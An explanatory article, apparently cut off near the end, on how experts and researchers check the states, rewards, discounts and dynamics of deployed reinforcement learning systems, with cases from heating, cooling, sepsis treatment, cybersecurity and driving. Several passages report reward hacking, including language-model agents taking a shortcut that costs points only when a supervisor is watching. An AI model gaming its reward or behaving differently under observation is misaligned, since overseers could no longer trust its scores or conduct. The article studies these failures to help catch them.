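# How domain experts and researchers check the assumptions of deployed reinforcement learning systems

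## What a reinforcement learning system assumes about its task

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a series of decisions from numerical feedback. After every step, the program receives a number instead of being shown the right decision, and a training algorithm adjusts its behaviour to make the total of those numbers as large as possible. Programs trained this way have beaten the best human players at Go and helped run cooling in data centres, and companies use the method to fine-tune language models. Medical researchers have been trying for some years to apply it to intensive care, mostly with old patient records.

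Before learning starts, someone has to write a *formulation*, a mathematical description of what the program can observe, what it can do, which results count as good and how the world responds. Taylor (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Requires Human-in-the-Loop Framing and Approaches*, points out that people have to supply the states, the actions and the reward, and that most research skips this work by starting from a finished formulation. A business has to build its own, and different people usually have the knowledge it needs. A *domain expert*, such as an intensive care physician or a heating engineer, knows the task. A *researcher* designs or trains the algorithm.

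### The parts of a formulation

For example, a program might heat one room overnight through a slow underfloor system. At each step, once every ten minutes, it reads the thermometer and the clock and turns the heating on or off. The two readings are its *state*, the information it has when it chooses. On and off are its *actions*. The *reward function* gives each step a number, such as −1 for every step with the heating on and −10 for every step between seven and nine in the morning when the room is below 19 degrees. A *policy* is a rule that says which action to take in each state, and one complete night of states and actions is a *trajectory*. The *dynamics* are how the room warms and cools in response to the heating. Engineers can estimate them from physics or from past nights to build a *dynamics model*. Running a policy inside that model produces a simulated night, called a *roll-out*.

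The algorithm tries to make the *return* large. This is the sum of the rewards along a trajectory, with later rewards counting for less where the formulation says so:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the first reward, r₁ is the next, and the sum runs to the last step. The *discount* γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) explains it as the chance, at each step, that the process continues, which gives an effective horizon of 1/(1 − γ) steps. With ten-minute steps, the horizon is about an hour and forty minutes for γ = 0.9 and nearly seventeen hours for γ = 0.99.

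The discount factor γ can reverse what the program does. Suppose the floor must be heated from one o'clock for the room to be warm at seven, and the floor then holds its warmth until nine. Discounted to one o'clock with γ = 0.9, six hours of heating cost about 9.8 and avoid penalties worth about 1.6, so the best policy leaves the room cold. With γ = 0.99, the heating costs about 30 and avoids penalties worth about 79, so the best policy heats the floor. The researcher who chose 0.9 may not know what kind of floor it is, and the heating engineer who knows it needs six hours has probably never heard of γ. *muPRL* (2024) classifies real faults in reinforcement learning programs and includes a poorly chosen discount factor as one type.

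*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes how DeepMind, Google and the building company Trane used reinforcement learning to run the cooling plant at two sites. The system's state was a list of 50 sensor readings, taken every five minutes. Each action set twelve values, such as target water temperatures, and the reward was minus the energy the plant used in those five minutes. Separate constraints covered comfort and safe operation. The team averaged energy use over a fixed look-ahead period instead of discounting future rewards, partly because facility managers find an average easier to understand.

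Most methods also assume the *Markov property*, which means the next state depends only on the current state and action. The heating program breaks this assumption. If the room is at seventeen degrees at five in the morning, its next temperature also depends on whether the floor has been heating for four hours or is cold. Adding the last few hours of heater settings to the state would mostly fix this. Gazi and colleagues note that a state containing the entire history always has the property, though it may be far too large to use.

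Under *partial observability*, the system cannot see some of the facts that affect the outcome, such as a window that someone left open. *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester, 2019) lists wear in motors, deposits in pipes and the mental state of a person using a recommender system as examples. In the system's data, the effects of such facts look like random noise or a world that keeps changing. Luo and colleagues follow normal practice in calling their sensor readings a "state", and they concede in a footnote that the system need not be Markovian with respect to those readings. An expert can say which of the missing facts matter.

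A program can learn from past records or while in use. In the first case, the researcher gives the algorithm a fixed log of what an earlier controller or the staff did. The log contains results only for the actions taken, so the researcher must estimate how a new policy would have done (off-policy evaluation). A factor that influenced both the staff's choice and the outcome (a confounder) can distort this estimate. In the second case, the program tries actions on the real system and learns from the results, so its mistakes can harm real people or equipment. Many projects mix the two. Luo and colleagues retrained their model every day on all the data so far, which came to only about 10,000 examples a month.

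### Solving the wrong problem well

A system can fail because its algorithm solves the stated problem badly, in which case more data, more training or a better algorithm may help. It can also fail because the stated problem is the wrong one, even if the algorithm solves it well. If the people who use the heated room get up at six, a program with the highest possible return still leaves them cold for an hour every morning, and better training will only make it do so more reliably.

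*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) defines this distinction exactly, using small simulated grid worlds that each have two scoring rules. The program receives a reward function R, while a performance function R*, hidden from the program, measures what the designers want. The paper calls a task a robustness problem if R and R* are identical and a specification problem if they differ. In one world, the program earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 per step. A box is in the way, and the short route pushes it somewhere it cannot be moved back from. R does not include the box, but R* subtracts 5 points if the box is stuck against a wall and 10 if it is in a corner. Leike and colleagues trained two algorithms, which learned to collect R quite well but scored poorly on R* in the specification problems.

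Evaluators cannot detect this kind of failure from a high score, because the score is computed from R. A policy that jams the box outscores a careful policy by exactly the steps it saves, so anyone comparing only the scores would pick it. Leike and colleagues could measure the gap only because they had written R* themselves. Nobody has R* written down for a real task, since anyone who did would use it as the reward. Someone who knows the task therefore has to examine the behaviour or the rule itself.

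More capable programs still have this difficulty. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) tested language models in text versions of the same simulated worlds. One world has a shortcut that costs points only while a supervisor is present, though the designers want the program to avoid it either way. GPT-5-mini averaged 28.09 on the visible reward there and 13.39 on the hidden one. The prompts stated no goal, which explains part of the shortfall. When Çağatan and Zhao told one model to complete laps in a boat-racing world, its hidden score rose from −9.06 to 21.96, against a maximum of roughly 45. When they trained smaller models directly on the visible reward, the gap between visible and hidden scores widened.

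By reading trajectories, Çağatan and Zhao also found that even the right measure can be high for a bad reason. In a world that tests whether a program avoids interruption, a model scored 41.27 on the hidden measure, close to the maximum, but its written reasoning showed that it had mistaken the interruption tile for an object to collect. The designers of these worlds deliberately created the gap between R and R*, so the results don't show how often real formulations contain one.

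### Where a formulation departs from reality

Researchers had a list of the practical obstacles by 2019. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues, then at Google Brain and DeepMind, named nine:

- learning from fixed logs
- learning on the real system from few samples
- large, continuous state and action spaces
- safety constraints
- partial observability
- unclear or competing rewards
- operators who want explanations
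- decisions in real time
- delays in sensors, equipment or rewards

Better algorithms can ease several of these difficulties, but others concern the description of the task. According to the 2019 paper, system owners often don't have a clear picture of what they want to optimise, and operators take many safety limits for granted without stating them. The paper recommends working on both problems in close collaboration with the experts. Seven years later, Gazi and colleagues focus on systems that interact with people, where the program gets too little contact with the real setting and the setting changes enough to force a redesign.

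A formulation can go wrong in its reward, in its states and actions, or in its dynamics.

Knox's lecture slides, *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, give a small example of a wrong reward. A program should reach a goal square as fast as possible. If it receives −1 per step, its return is minus the time taken, which matches what the designer wants. Suppose it instead receives +1 for each move towards the goal and 0 for any other move. From four squares away, the direct route yields 4, but stepping back and forth just short of the goal yields 1 for every two moves indefinitely, so the program gets more reward by never arriving. The +1 was meant as *reward shaping*, which is extra reward added to guide learning. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows mathematically that rewarding a means as if it were an end, even slightly, can produce severely wrong behaviour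 in some environments.

Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, observes that in hospitals, a reward based on length of stay can favour premature discharge. A physician who proposes this reward knows what premature discharge does to patients, but may need a researcher to explain how thoroughly an optimiser will exploit any way of shortening a stay. Combining their knowledge is slow even when both are willing. Luo and colleagues, for example, found it very hard to get specific penalty values for breaking the cooling plant's operating limits.

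Errors in the states and actions often start with a misunderstanding of what a record means. Zhao's example is a medical database in which an "action" is the order for a treatment, not its delivery. A program trained on it would link a patient's recovery to a drug that was given hours later or not at all. Nurses and physicians know how the entries are made, while the researcher knows which entries reached the program and what was removed or filled in during data preparation. The cooling plants had a similar problem because the building's own management system ran safety checks and could change the program's action before passing it to the equipment.

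The cooling project also illustrates assumptions about the dynamics. Its core algorithm came from Google's data centres, where demand for cooling is fairly stable. In a commercial building, demand changes often with the number of people inside, and the team had to add features and rules based on knowledge of such buildings. A building engineer can describe how demand changes over a day and how long the plant takes to respond, while the researcher knows where the data are thin and how errors grow when each step of a roll-out starts from the last step's prediction. A model that fits past data closely may still produce a poor policy. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cites experiments with a simulated running robot in which the correlation between a model's fit to the data and the reward its policy earned was as low as 0.07.

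These errors overlap. For example, if the state leaves out how worn a pump is, the dynamics appear to drift in the data as the pump wears.

### What "deployed" covers

Taylor counts a task as real-world when the program's decisions have consequences in the real world, which excludes simulated games. This definition still covers very different situations, some of which provide stronger evidence than others.

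In live control, the program's actions go to the equipment, so researchers can measure its effects. Luo and colleagues alternated days between their program and Trane's existing controller, to even out the weather, and report energy savings of about 9% at one site and 13% at the other. This is direct evidence from a fair comparison, but it covers two sites and a task whose main reward can be measured with a meter.

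A system that advises professionals is harder to judge. Clinicians may accept, change, delay or ignore a recommendation, so Zhao stresses that any outcome depends on both the clinician and the program. A result may be good because clinicians rejected the program's bad advice.

Trials with real participants can separate the program's effect from other causes because the design randomises who receives what, and when. HeartSteps, a phone-based system that encourages physical activity, has been through four such trials with different groups of adults. But Gazi and colleagues point out that a trial usually has to fix its algorithm in advance, so researchers can't correct a mistake in the formulation until the next trial. The reward in trials like these is also often a short-term behaviour, such as walking more this week, which may not lead to better health in five years.

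Consumer products, such as recommender systems and chatbots, produce far more data, but the data covers much less of the situation. The operator sees clicks and ratings but can't observe the user's state of mind. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues also note that the true reward for a recommendation may take weeks to appear.

Much of the medical literature belongs to none of these groups and consists of simulations and retrospective studies, which score a policy against old records. Zhao argues that a good score on a historical dataset is not evidence that a policy will improve care, and that the evidence required should rise with how immediate and irreversible the program's actions are. By that standard, suggesting a walk requires much less evidence than changing the dose of a drug that supports blood pressure.

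## Writing the formulation down so that experts can dispute it

Domain experts can only dispute a formulation they can read. Often it exists as code plus a summary in a paper, and the two may not match. In *Trajectory Inspection*, Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020) rebuilt a well-known program for treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from its public code. The paper about the program gives a window from 24 hours before the onset of sepsis to 48 hours after it, but the code uses 28 hours before and 52 hours after. The paper counts 48 patient variables, while the code uses 47. These differences are small, but a physician who had approved the program described in the paper would not have approved exactly the one that ran.

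Joint checking therefore starts with a written list of every assumption, compared line by line with the code. Each entry needs a reason, an owner, the evidence for it and an observation that would refute it. For the underfloor heating program, one entry could look like this:

- Assumption: the next temperature depends only on the current temperature, the time and whether the heating is on.
- Reason: the house already had a thermometer and a clock.
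- Owner: the researcher.
- Evidence: none so far.
- Refuted if: on two nights the room is at 17 degrees at five o'clock, the program uses the same settings, and the temperatures differ by a degree an hour later.

The owner is one named person who can change the entry and has to respond when someone disputes it. If there is no evidence yet, "none so far" is a useful answer in the evidence field, because the heating engineer then knows where to look first. The last field, for an observation that would challenge the entry, is usually the hardest to fill in. If nobody can think of one, the entry is either too vague to test or a preference. Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022) point out in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* that model cards, the summaries that developers publish with machine learning models, do not record what evidence would challenge the designers' assumptions.

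*SoK* (McFadden, Foley and colleagues, 2026), a review of reinforcement learning for cybersecurity, sets out what a complete description contains: the meaning of every value in the state, all the actions and their link to the real task, how actions change the state, what ends a trajectory, and the full reward formula with a reason for each part. A verbal summary isn't enough, because formulas that fit the same summary can lead to very different policies. The paper's example is a reward for detecting attacks with a penalty for false alarms. If a detection adds 10 to the reward and a false alarm subtracts 1, the best policy raises an alarm whenever the chance of an attack is above 9%. If the two numbers are swapped, the threshold rises to 91%.

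### Questions a non-specialist can answer

To check whether the state is Markov, researchers can ask a heating engineer, "If you knew only the temperature, the time and the heater setting, what else would you ask before predicting the temperature in ten minutes?" She can answer that she would ask about the floor, whereas she can do little with the question "Is the state Markov?"

The second question works because it describes a case from her job and asks for a prediction, which may contradict the researcher's view. Researchers can rewrite most of a formulation this way. For the engineer, the heating program's penalties of 1 point for heating and 10 for a cold room become the question "Would you run the heating for up to 100 minutes to avoid ten minutes of cold?" The discount factor becomes the question of whether six hours of heating now are worth two warm hours at breakfast.

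Questions that invite agreement are less useful than questions that ask for exceptions. Few experts will object if a researcher asks whether ten-minute steps seem reasonable, but asking "When did you last have to act faster than that?" may reveal a case where those steps are too slow.

Some assumptions are so deep in the code that nobody thinks to list them. McFadden and colleagues trained programs to defend a simulated network of 13 machines, in which the defender moved before the attacker at each step. The defenders averaged −17.2, where 0 is the best possible score. When the attacker moved first, the same defenders averaged −72.7. A security analyst who read "the defender always moves first" would probably have objected at once.

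### Whether the task is a sequence at all

The first entry on the list should be that the task is sequential, since everything else in the formulation depends on it. Experts can check this by asking whether a different decision now would change the next case. Treating a sepsis patient is sequential because a litre of fluid changes her blood pressure, and perhaps her breathing, before the next decision. Labelling stored network connections as harmless or malicious is not, because the label on one connection doesn't affect which connection comes next in the file.

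Researchers can still treat the file as one long trajectory, with a reward of 1 for each correct label. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the program labels everything correctly. The return from any connection onwards is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, and 9 of those 10 points come from later connections that the current label did not affect. Those 9 points are the same whichever label the program picks, so they would do no harm with unlimited data. With limited data they add noise, and the program can also learn patterns from the order of the file, for example that attacks come in runs, when the runs only reflect how someone recorded the data. McFadden and colleagues warn that such policies exploit artificial patterns and then fail in use. For independent decisions they suggest a *contextual bandit*, which learns about each decision only from that decision's reward.

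The task may become sequential when the system goes live. If an attacker responds to a block by trying again from another address, the label affects the next connection. The analyst is more likely to know whether attackers do this than the researcher who has the data file.

### What 66 cybersecurity papers left out

McFadden and colleagues measured how often published work falls short of a complete and correct formulation. Their searches in April and December 2025 found 1,603 papers, of which 363 came from highly ranked venues or had more than ten citations a year. From these, they kept only papers whose main contribution was applying deep reinforcement learning (which uses neural networks) directly to a security task, such as detecting intruders or finding flaws in websites. This left 66 papers from 2018 to 2025.

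The team defined 11 pitfalls after a pilot reading of 37 of the 66 papers. Two reviewers then separately marked each pitfall as present, partly present or absent in every paper. They agreed on 81.5% of the judgements and settled the rest by discussion, choosing the milder mark in ambiguous cases. Every paper had at least two pitfalls, and the average was 5.8, including partial cases. The review's figures for clear cases alone add up to about three per paper, which is still a lot for prominent work.

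Only 27 of the 66 papers described the formulation completely, while 35 left it partly unspecified and four left it fully unspecified. The state (the information the program acts on) was unclear in 22 papers, the transitions (how actions change the state) in 18, the actions in 14 and the reward in 10. It is a little surprising that the reward was unclear least often, since much of the worry about reinforcement learning concerns rewards. Authors seem to know that they must state the reward, but to be less careful about describing the state.

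The reviewers also found modelling errors in about a third of the papers (clear errors in 17 and minor ones in 6), mostly in the states and transitions. Some formulations broke the Markov property, and others did not match the security task. In their own experiment, McFadden and colleagues improved one published program just by separating facts that its state had merged. Eight papers neither argued for using reinforcement learning nor compared it with other methods.

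These figures describe papers, which can omit details recorded elsewhere, so the 35 partly unspecified formulations may be complete in somebody's code. A clearly written formulation can also be wrong in ways that only a person who runs the network would notice. The most important limitation is that the review has no sample of live systems. Companies may document their systems better than academics do, because they have to maintain them, or worse, because no referee asks them to. The review doesn't show which is true, or how often a pitfall led to a breach. McFadden and colleagues also chose not to release the marks for individual papers, to keep the exercise constructive, so outsiders can't check particular judgements.

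### The AI Clinician as a list of assumptions

Ji and colleagues rebuilt the AI Clinician, a program that Komorowski, Celi and colleagues trained on old hospital records (*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, 2018). It recommends doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). *Artificial intelligence in health care* gives the medical background. Sepsis becomes septic shock when fluids alone can't maintain a patient's blood pressure, and more than 40% of patients with septic shock die in hospital. Physicians have traditionally aimed for an average arterial pressure above 65 mmHg, but they still debate the target and the right balance of fluids and vasopressors.

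The 2018 work was a retrospective study, and no patient received treatment on the program's advice. It makes a good worked example because the team published its choices and many of its reasons. The table has an entry for each main choice, with a question that a physician might ask.

| Assumption | Published reason | A physician's question | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program decides once every 4 hours. | A compromise between the available data and the ability to model sudden changes | "What if her blood pressure collapses ten minutes after the last decision?" | Staff often change doses several times within 4 hours. |
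| At each step, a patient belongs to one of 750 clusters of similar measurements. | Enough clusters for detail, with enough patients in each | "Would I treat any two patients in this cluster the same way?" | Physicians choose different treatments for patients from the same cluster. |
| There are 25 actions: five levels of fluid combined with five levels of vasopressor. | More treatments would need a much larger dataset | "Where are the antibiotics, or the operation to drain the infection?" | Patients with the same cluster and doses fare differently depending on when antibiotics began. |
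| The reward is +100 for survival to 90 days and −100 for death, with nothing in between. | Long-term survival is what matters to patients | "Is a patient who needs dialysis for life as good a result as one who recovers fully?" | Patients and families rank the two outcomes far apart. |
| γ is 0.99 per step. | Late deaths should count nearly as much as early ones | "Why should a death on the third day count for less at all?" | Nobody on the ward would accept an earlier death in one patient to postpone it in another on these terms. |
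| A trajectory has at most 20 steps, or 80 hours. | The study concerns the early treatment of sepsis | "What happens to a patient who still needs the drugs when the record stops?" | Treatment after the cut-off changes who survives. |

A working list would name an owner for each line. An intensive care physician might own the reward, and whoever prepared the records might own the 4-hour steps. The list would also have more lines, including one for a change in how deaths were counted. The second database, on which the team tested the program, had no 90-day follow-up, so they used deaths in hospital instead. In the training data, the two measures gave different death rates, 11.3% in hospital and 18.9% within 90 days.

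The entries also constrain each other. Combining 750 clusters with 25 actions gives 18,750 pairs. The training data held about 13,700 admissions of roughly 14 steps each, or about ten examples per pair on average, and far fewer for unusual treatments. A physician who asks for finer clusters or a third drug is asking the researcher to estimate more from the same patients. The team did limit the program to actions that clinicians had taken fairly often. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, reported that in 513 of the 750 clusters, clinicians had chosen the recommended action more than 5% of the time. In the other 237, they had chosen it less often, and a physician would want to know which few patients had received it.

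The 2019 paper replies to critics and gives the reasons for several entries in more detail than the original. Jeter and colleagues had argued for more attention to short-term goals, particularly avoiding low blood pressure, and for a faster loop that adjusts treatment when pressure falls. Komorowski and colleagues answered that randomised trials had found no difference in deaths between blood pressure targets, and that treatments aimed at short-term measures such as urine output had sometimes worsened survival. This is good evidence against rewarding blood pressure alone, but it doesn't show that survival at 90 days is a sufficient reward. They partly conceded the criticism of the time step, calling 4 hours "quite coarse" and an initial trade-off. They also stressed that the program was a proof of concept and nowhere near ready for clinical use.

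The exchange was useful, but it came after publication, when others were already building on the work. Komorowski and colleagues counted well over a dozen preprints that used their sepsis dataset by March 2019. *Machine learning-guided early treatment of sepsis* (Brant, Kennedy and colleagues, 2021) used 4-hour steps, clustered states, a five-by-five grid of doses and 90-day survival in a retrospective study of patients from 14 hospitals in Pennsylvania. Sharing a formulation makes studies easier to compare, but it can also turn a choice that one team described as provisional into a convention. A list that records the reason for each choice makes this easier to notice.

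### Reward Reports and the need for revision

An assumption can be true at launch and false a year later, sometimes because the system itself has changed the dynamics of its environment. *Designing societally beneficial reinforcement learning systems* (Lambert, Snoswell and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a news recommender that is rewarded for clicks. Its designers treat the supply of articles as fixed, but editors learn which headlines it favours and start writing clickbait.

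For this reason Gilbert and colleagues propose Reward Reports, documents that a system's designers keep revising for as long as it runs. A report has six sections:

- system details, such as who deploys the system and for how long
- the intent of the optimisation, including known ways of gaming the reward
- the institutional interface, meaning the people and organisations that the system affects
- implementation
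- evaluation
- maintenance

Many of the questions match the fields of an assumption list. Designers have to say where each performance measure came from, how they scaled the parts of the reward, which dynamics they left out of the formulation, and why a simpler method would not be enough. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) extends the idea to AI systems that were not built with reinforcement learning but take in data from their surroundings after launch.

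The maintenance section is the main difference from earlier forms of documentation. It sets a date for the next review and names events that force an earlier one, such as a safety measure crossing a threshold. A changelog records each change and what prompted it. In Hugging Face's *Brief introduction to RL documentation*, users who notice harmful or unexpected behaviour can also add entries to the changelog. An assumption list needs the same review dates, triggers and changelog, because an observation that refutes an assumption is only useful if someone is looking for it and has to act on it.

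There is little evidence that operators use Reward Reports. The most developed example covers BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released to the public in August 2022 and meant to improve with user feedback. Gilbert and colleagues wrote that report themselves, in correspondence with Meta's designers. It includes sensible questions, such as what outputs would make the designers take the chatbot offline and who could veto its operation. Their other examples are a film recommender, a game-playing program and a traffic controller, which Lambert and colleagues describe as a hypothetical deployment. The team acknowledges on the project's website, Reward Reports, that many questions remain about how well the framework applies to different systems.

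Nathan Lambert explains on Hugging Face's page that many influential systems belong to private companies under little regulation, so the burden of documentation "falls on the public". But outsiders can fill in only part of the form. They can describe how a chatbot affects its users, but not which data the company discarded or how it weighted the reward. The published examples illustrate the form's questions but don't test whether answering them helps a team catch more errors. The argument for the method seems strong, but very little experience supports it.

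### When experts, users and operators want different things

Physicians disagree with each other, and patients, nurses and hospital managers may each want something else. Gilbert and colleagues argue that deciding what a system optimises amounts to a political decision, because it shifts risks between groups. In Los Gatos, California, one of their cases, navigation software congested suburban streets by sending drivers along them as short cuts. A routing expert could have confirmed every line of a formulation based on travel time, but residents would have objected to what it left out. In a similar example from Lambert and colleagues, a self-driving car whose sensors cover only the road surface leaves pedestrians responsible for their own safety.

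The refuting observation helps to separate disagreements that a trial could settle from those that need another kind of judgment. If two physicians dispute whether a lower blood pressure target increases deaths, a trial could decide it, and Komorowski and colleagues mention one under way in 2019. The entry should then record both views and the result that would settle the matter. No trial can decide whether survival with permanent dialysis is worth as much as full recovery. Physicians know how often permanent dialysis happens and what it involves, but patients have a better claim to say how bad it is. Hospital managers know how many staff they can spare to check the program's advice.

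When groups disagree about a weight, averaging their answers is usually a mistake. If one group would weight a harm at 1 and another group would weight it at 10, using 5.5 gives a policy that neither group chose. It is better for someone with authority over the decision to choose the weight, sign the entry and record who objected.

Concerns that are left out of the reward can still go in the document. Reward Reports have a field for *oversight metrics*, which the designers monitor but don't reward, such as differences in performance between demographic groups. Designers also use the form to explain how people can contest the system's decisions, and one suggested way is to give a named group the power to demand an audit. But the operator normally fills in the form and decides which groups to name. Gilbert and colleagues try to counter this by asking designers to list the affected parties whose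 interests they do not intend to consider. A company has a reason to keep that list short, so someone outside the company should read it too.

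## Testing a reward function on cases where the right ranking is clear

Even when a team writes down its reward function in full, a domain expert may be unable to judge the numbers in it. Few driving instructors could say whether a collision should subtract 10 points or 10,000. But any of them can say that a car left in its parking space did better than one that crashed on the way to its destination, and a researcher can then calculate whether the reward function ranks the two the same way. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) developed eight checks, some as simple as this one, and applied them to 19 papers on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars. Most of the checks don't need a trained program, so a team can run them before training.

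### The eight checks

Four of the checks identify a fault in the reward function, while the other four only indicate that someone should look more closely. Knox and colleagues do not say who should run each check, but what a check requires mostly determines who should.

| Check | What counts as failing | Result | Who can run it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Some reward is for a way of behaving, with no guarantee that the best policy stays the same. | Fault | Researcher, with an expert to say which terms measure results |
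| Preference order | People agree that one trajectory is better, but the other has the higher return. | Fault | Expert ranks, researcher computes |
| Risk tolerance | The higher return goes to a gamble that people would refuse. | Fault | Expert or regulator sets the acceptable risk, researcher computes |
| Loopholes | A trained program behaves badly because this raises its return. | Fault | Expert spots the behaviour, researcher traces it |
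| Missing attributes | A result that matters has no term. | Warning | Expert |
| Redundant attributes | Two terms measure the same result. | Warning | Researcher, with an expert if the overlap is partial |
| Trial-and-error design | The designer changed the reward until the program performed well. | Warning | Researcher alone |
| Incomplete description | The write-up omits the reward, discount, ending conditions or step length. | Warning | Researcher alone |

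The shaping check needs an expert because it takes knowledge of the task to tell whether a term rewards a result or a method. In one of the 19 papers, the reward function gives a car credit for keeping to the right-hand lane when that lane is free. Some US states require this, so there the term measures whether the car obeys the law, while elsewhere it is only advice on how to drive.

To check for a loophole, the researcher takes a trajectory in which the program did something odd, makes the smallest edit that removes the odd behaviour, and computes the return for both versions. If the original has the higher return, the reward function encourages the behaviour. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) reports an example from retraining Roach, an earlier driving program, in simulation. Roach's reward function gives points for matching a target speed, which is zero at a red light. The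 simulator's lights have long red phases and short green ones, so some training runs produced cars that waited at green lights for the next red, collecting points with no risk of a collision. Many runs eventually stopped doing this, but the finished programs still slowed down as they approached a green light. A driving instructor would immediately find this strange, though a researcher might mistake it for caution. Loopholes are harder to trace in a live system because nobody can rerun the day with one action changed.

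An outcome with no term in the reward function has a weight of zero. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, list nine driving papers whose rewards leave out comfort, so systems trained on those rewards are not penalized for a rough ride. They also note that the simplest collision penalty is the same for a slow bump as for hitting a pedestrian at speed. A domain expert can notice such gaps more easily than a researcher because she knows what else can go wrong on a drive.

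Redundant terms are easier to find than to repair. If one term penalises collisions and another penalises repair costs, damage to the car counts twice. But each term also covers something the other doesn't, because collisions hurt people and rough driving wears out a car even without a collision. Knox and colleagues suggest splitting the collision term into harm to people and animals, harm to other objects, and repair costs, then dropping the last part because the repair term already covers it.

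Knox and colleagues studied ten papers in detail, and only one stated its reward, discount factor, ending conditions and step length in full. They had to write to the researchers behind the other nine.

### A crash and a parked car

The preference test starts with two trajectories that everyone would rank the same way. Knox and colleagues chose a drive that goes well until the car crashes halfway to its destination, and a car that stays parked. If the reward function ranks a pair differently than people do, it has a fault, and the fault is serious when people strongly prefer one trajectory to the other.

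The paper that introduced CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, has a reward function that shows how the calculation works. It gives 1 point for each metre of progress and 0.05 points for each km/h of added speed. It subtracts 2 points if the car is entirely in the wrong lane and 0.00002 points for total collision damage. Suppose the route is 1 km long and the car reaches 60 km/h, then swerves into the other lane and wrecks itself at the halfway point. Its return is

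500 + 0.05 × 60 − 2 − 0.00002 ≈ 501

The parked car gets 0, so the reward function ranks the crash far above it. The penalty for the damage itself equals the reward for moving 0.02 millimetres.

Nine of the ten papers allowed this calculation, and in seven of them the crash had the higher return. Knox and colleagues did not compute returns for the nine papers outside the detailed group, but those papers' reward functions looked about as bad. The programs drove mostly in simulators, and one of the seven failing rewards was for a racing game, where real safety standards don't apply. Some returns depend on guesses, such as a route length of 1 km where a paper gave none, but most margins are too wide for this to matter. Among the other six failing rewards, one gave the crash 599 points against 25, and another gave it 16,900 against 0.

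Knox and colleagues added up the rewards without a discount, although nearly all the papers used one in training. A discount would hardly have helped, because with γ = 0.99 and ten steps per second, a crash 30 seconds away keeps only about 5% of its penalty, while the reward for driving off comes immediately.

The test also works in medicine. The AI Clinician's reward for survival was +100, discounted by 0.99 per step. If one sepsis patient recovers fully after 14 steps and another leaves hospital after 10 steps but needs dialysis for life, the first outcome is worth about 87 at admission and the second about 90. A physician can tell that this ranking is wrong without knowing any reinforcement learning. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* describes a *trajectory alignment coefficient*, which can summarise many such pairs as a single score.

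### How many crashes a reward function allows

Two of the nine driving rewards ranked the parked car above the crash. Ranking these two outcomes correctly is still not enough, because a real policy arrives on most trips and crashes on some, rather than choosing between a certain crash and a certain arrival. The reward function determines how many crashes are acceptable.

Call the crash A, the parked car B and the successful drive C. If a program succeeds with probability p and otherwise crashes, its average return from driving is pG(C) + (1 − p)G(A). Driving and staying parked are worth the same when

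G(B) = pG(C) + (1 − p)G(A)

Solving for p gives the *indifference point*:

p = (G(B) − G(A)) / (G(C) − G(A))

Knox's lecture slides use returns of 10 for success, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. Driving and staying parked then have the same average return when the probability of success is p = 50/60 = 5/6, or five successful drives for every crash. A program that succeeds more often than this gets a higher average return from driving. If it crashes on one trip in ten, for example, its average return is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, which is more than the 0 for staying parked. The returns rank the three outcomes correctly, but they favor driving even at a crash rate no passenger would accept.

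Knox and colleagues convert the indifference point into a distance that people can compare with human driving:

km per collision = (p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × route length

The fraction p/(1 − p) is the number of successful drives per crash, and the 0.5 adds the half route driven before the crash. On a 10 km route, the example gives (5 + 0.5) × 10 = 55 km per collision.

One of the two rewards that passed the preference test was for crossing an intersection. It subtracts 0.01 at every step and 10 for a collision, and adds 1 for reaching the other side. Knox and colleagues estimated returns of −10.1 for a crash, −1 for waiting until time runs out and 0.8 for success. With these returns, trying to cross has the same expected return as waiting when the probability of success, p, is about 0.83. Since the crossing is about 20 metres long, this comes to one collision every 110 metres. The other reward,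 for driving through crowds, allowed one collision per kilometre.

For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated the collision rate of drunk teenage drivers. They took the rate of police-reported collisions for American drivers aged 16 and 17 and multiplied it by 37, an estimate of how much a blood alcohol level of 0.08 or more raises the risk. The result works out to roughly one collision every 2,000 km. Even the strictest of the nine rewards allowed about 2,000 times as many collisions. Under the seven that failed the preference test, a program gains by driving even if it crashes every time.

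The distance for the intersection paper is a little low, because real cars drive many easy kilometres between difficult crossings. But even at only one such crossing per kilometre, the reward would allow a collision about every 6 km.

The formula can also be used in reverse. A safety engineer may not know what reward to assign a collision, but she can say how rare collisions must be. If she says one per 100,000 km, a 10 km route needs 9,999.5 successes per crash. With success worth 10 and staying parked worth 0, the crash must be worth −99,995 instead of −50. The researcher also has to check that the algorithm receives this value. Knox warns in his slides about clipping, in which training software limits every reward to a fixed range. If the range is −1 to 1, the crash counts as −1 and the arrival as 1, and the requirement falls to one success per crash.

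### The objection that heavy penalties stop learning

A program that has just started training crashes nearly every time it moves. If it loses 100,000 points for each crash, it soon learns that staying parked is better than driving at its current skill level, so it never gets the practice it needs. On this view, the small penalties in the driving papers were necessary for training to work.

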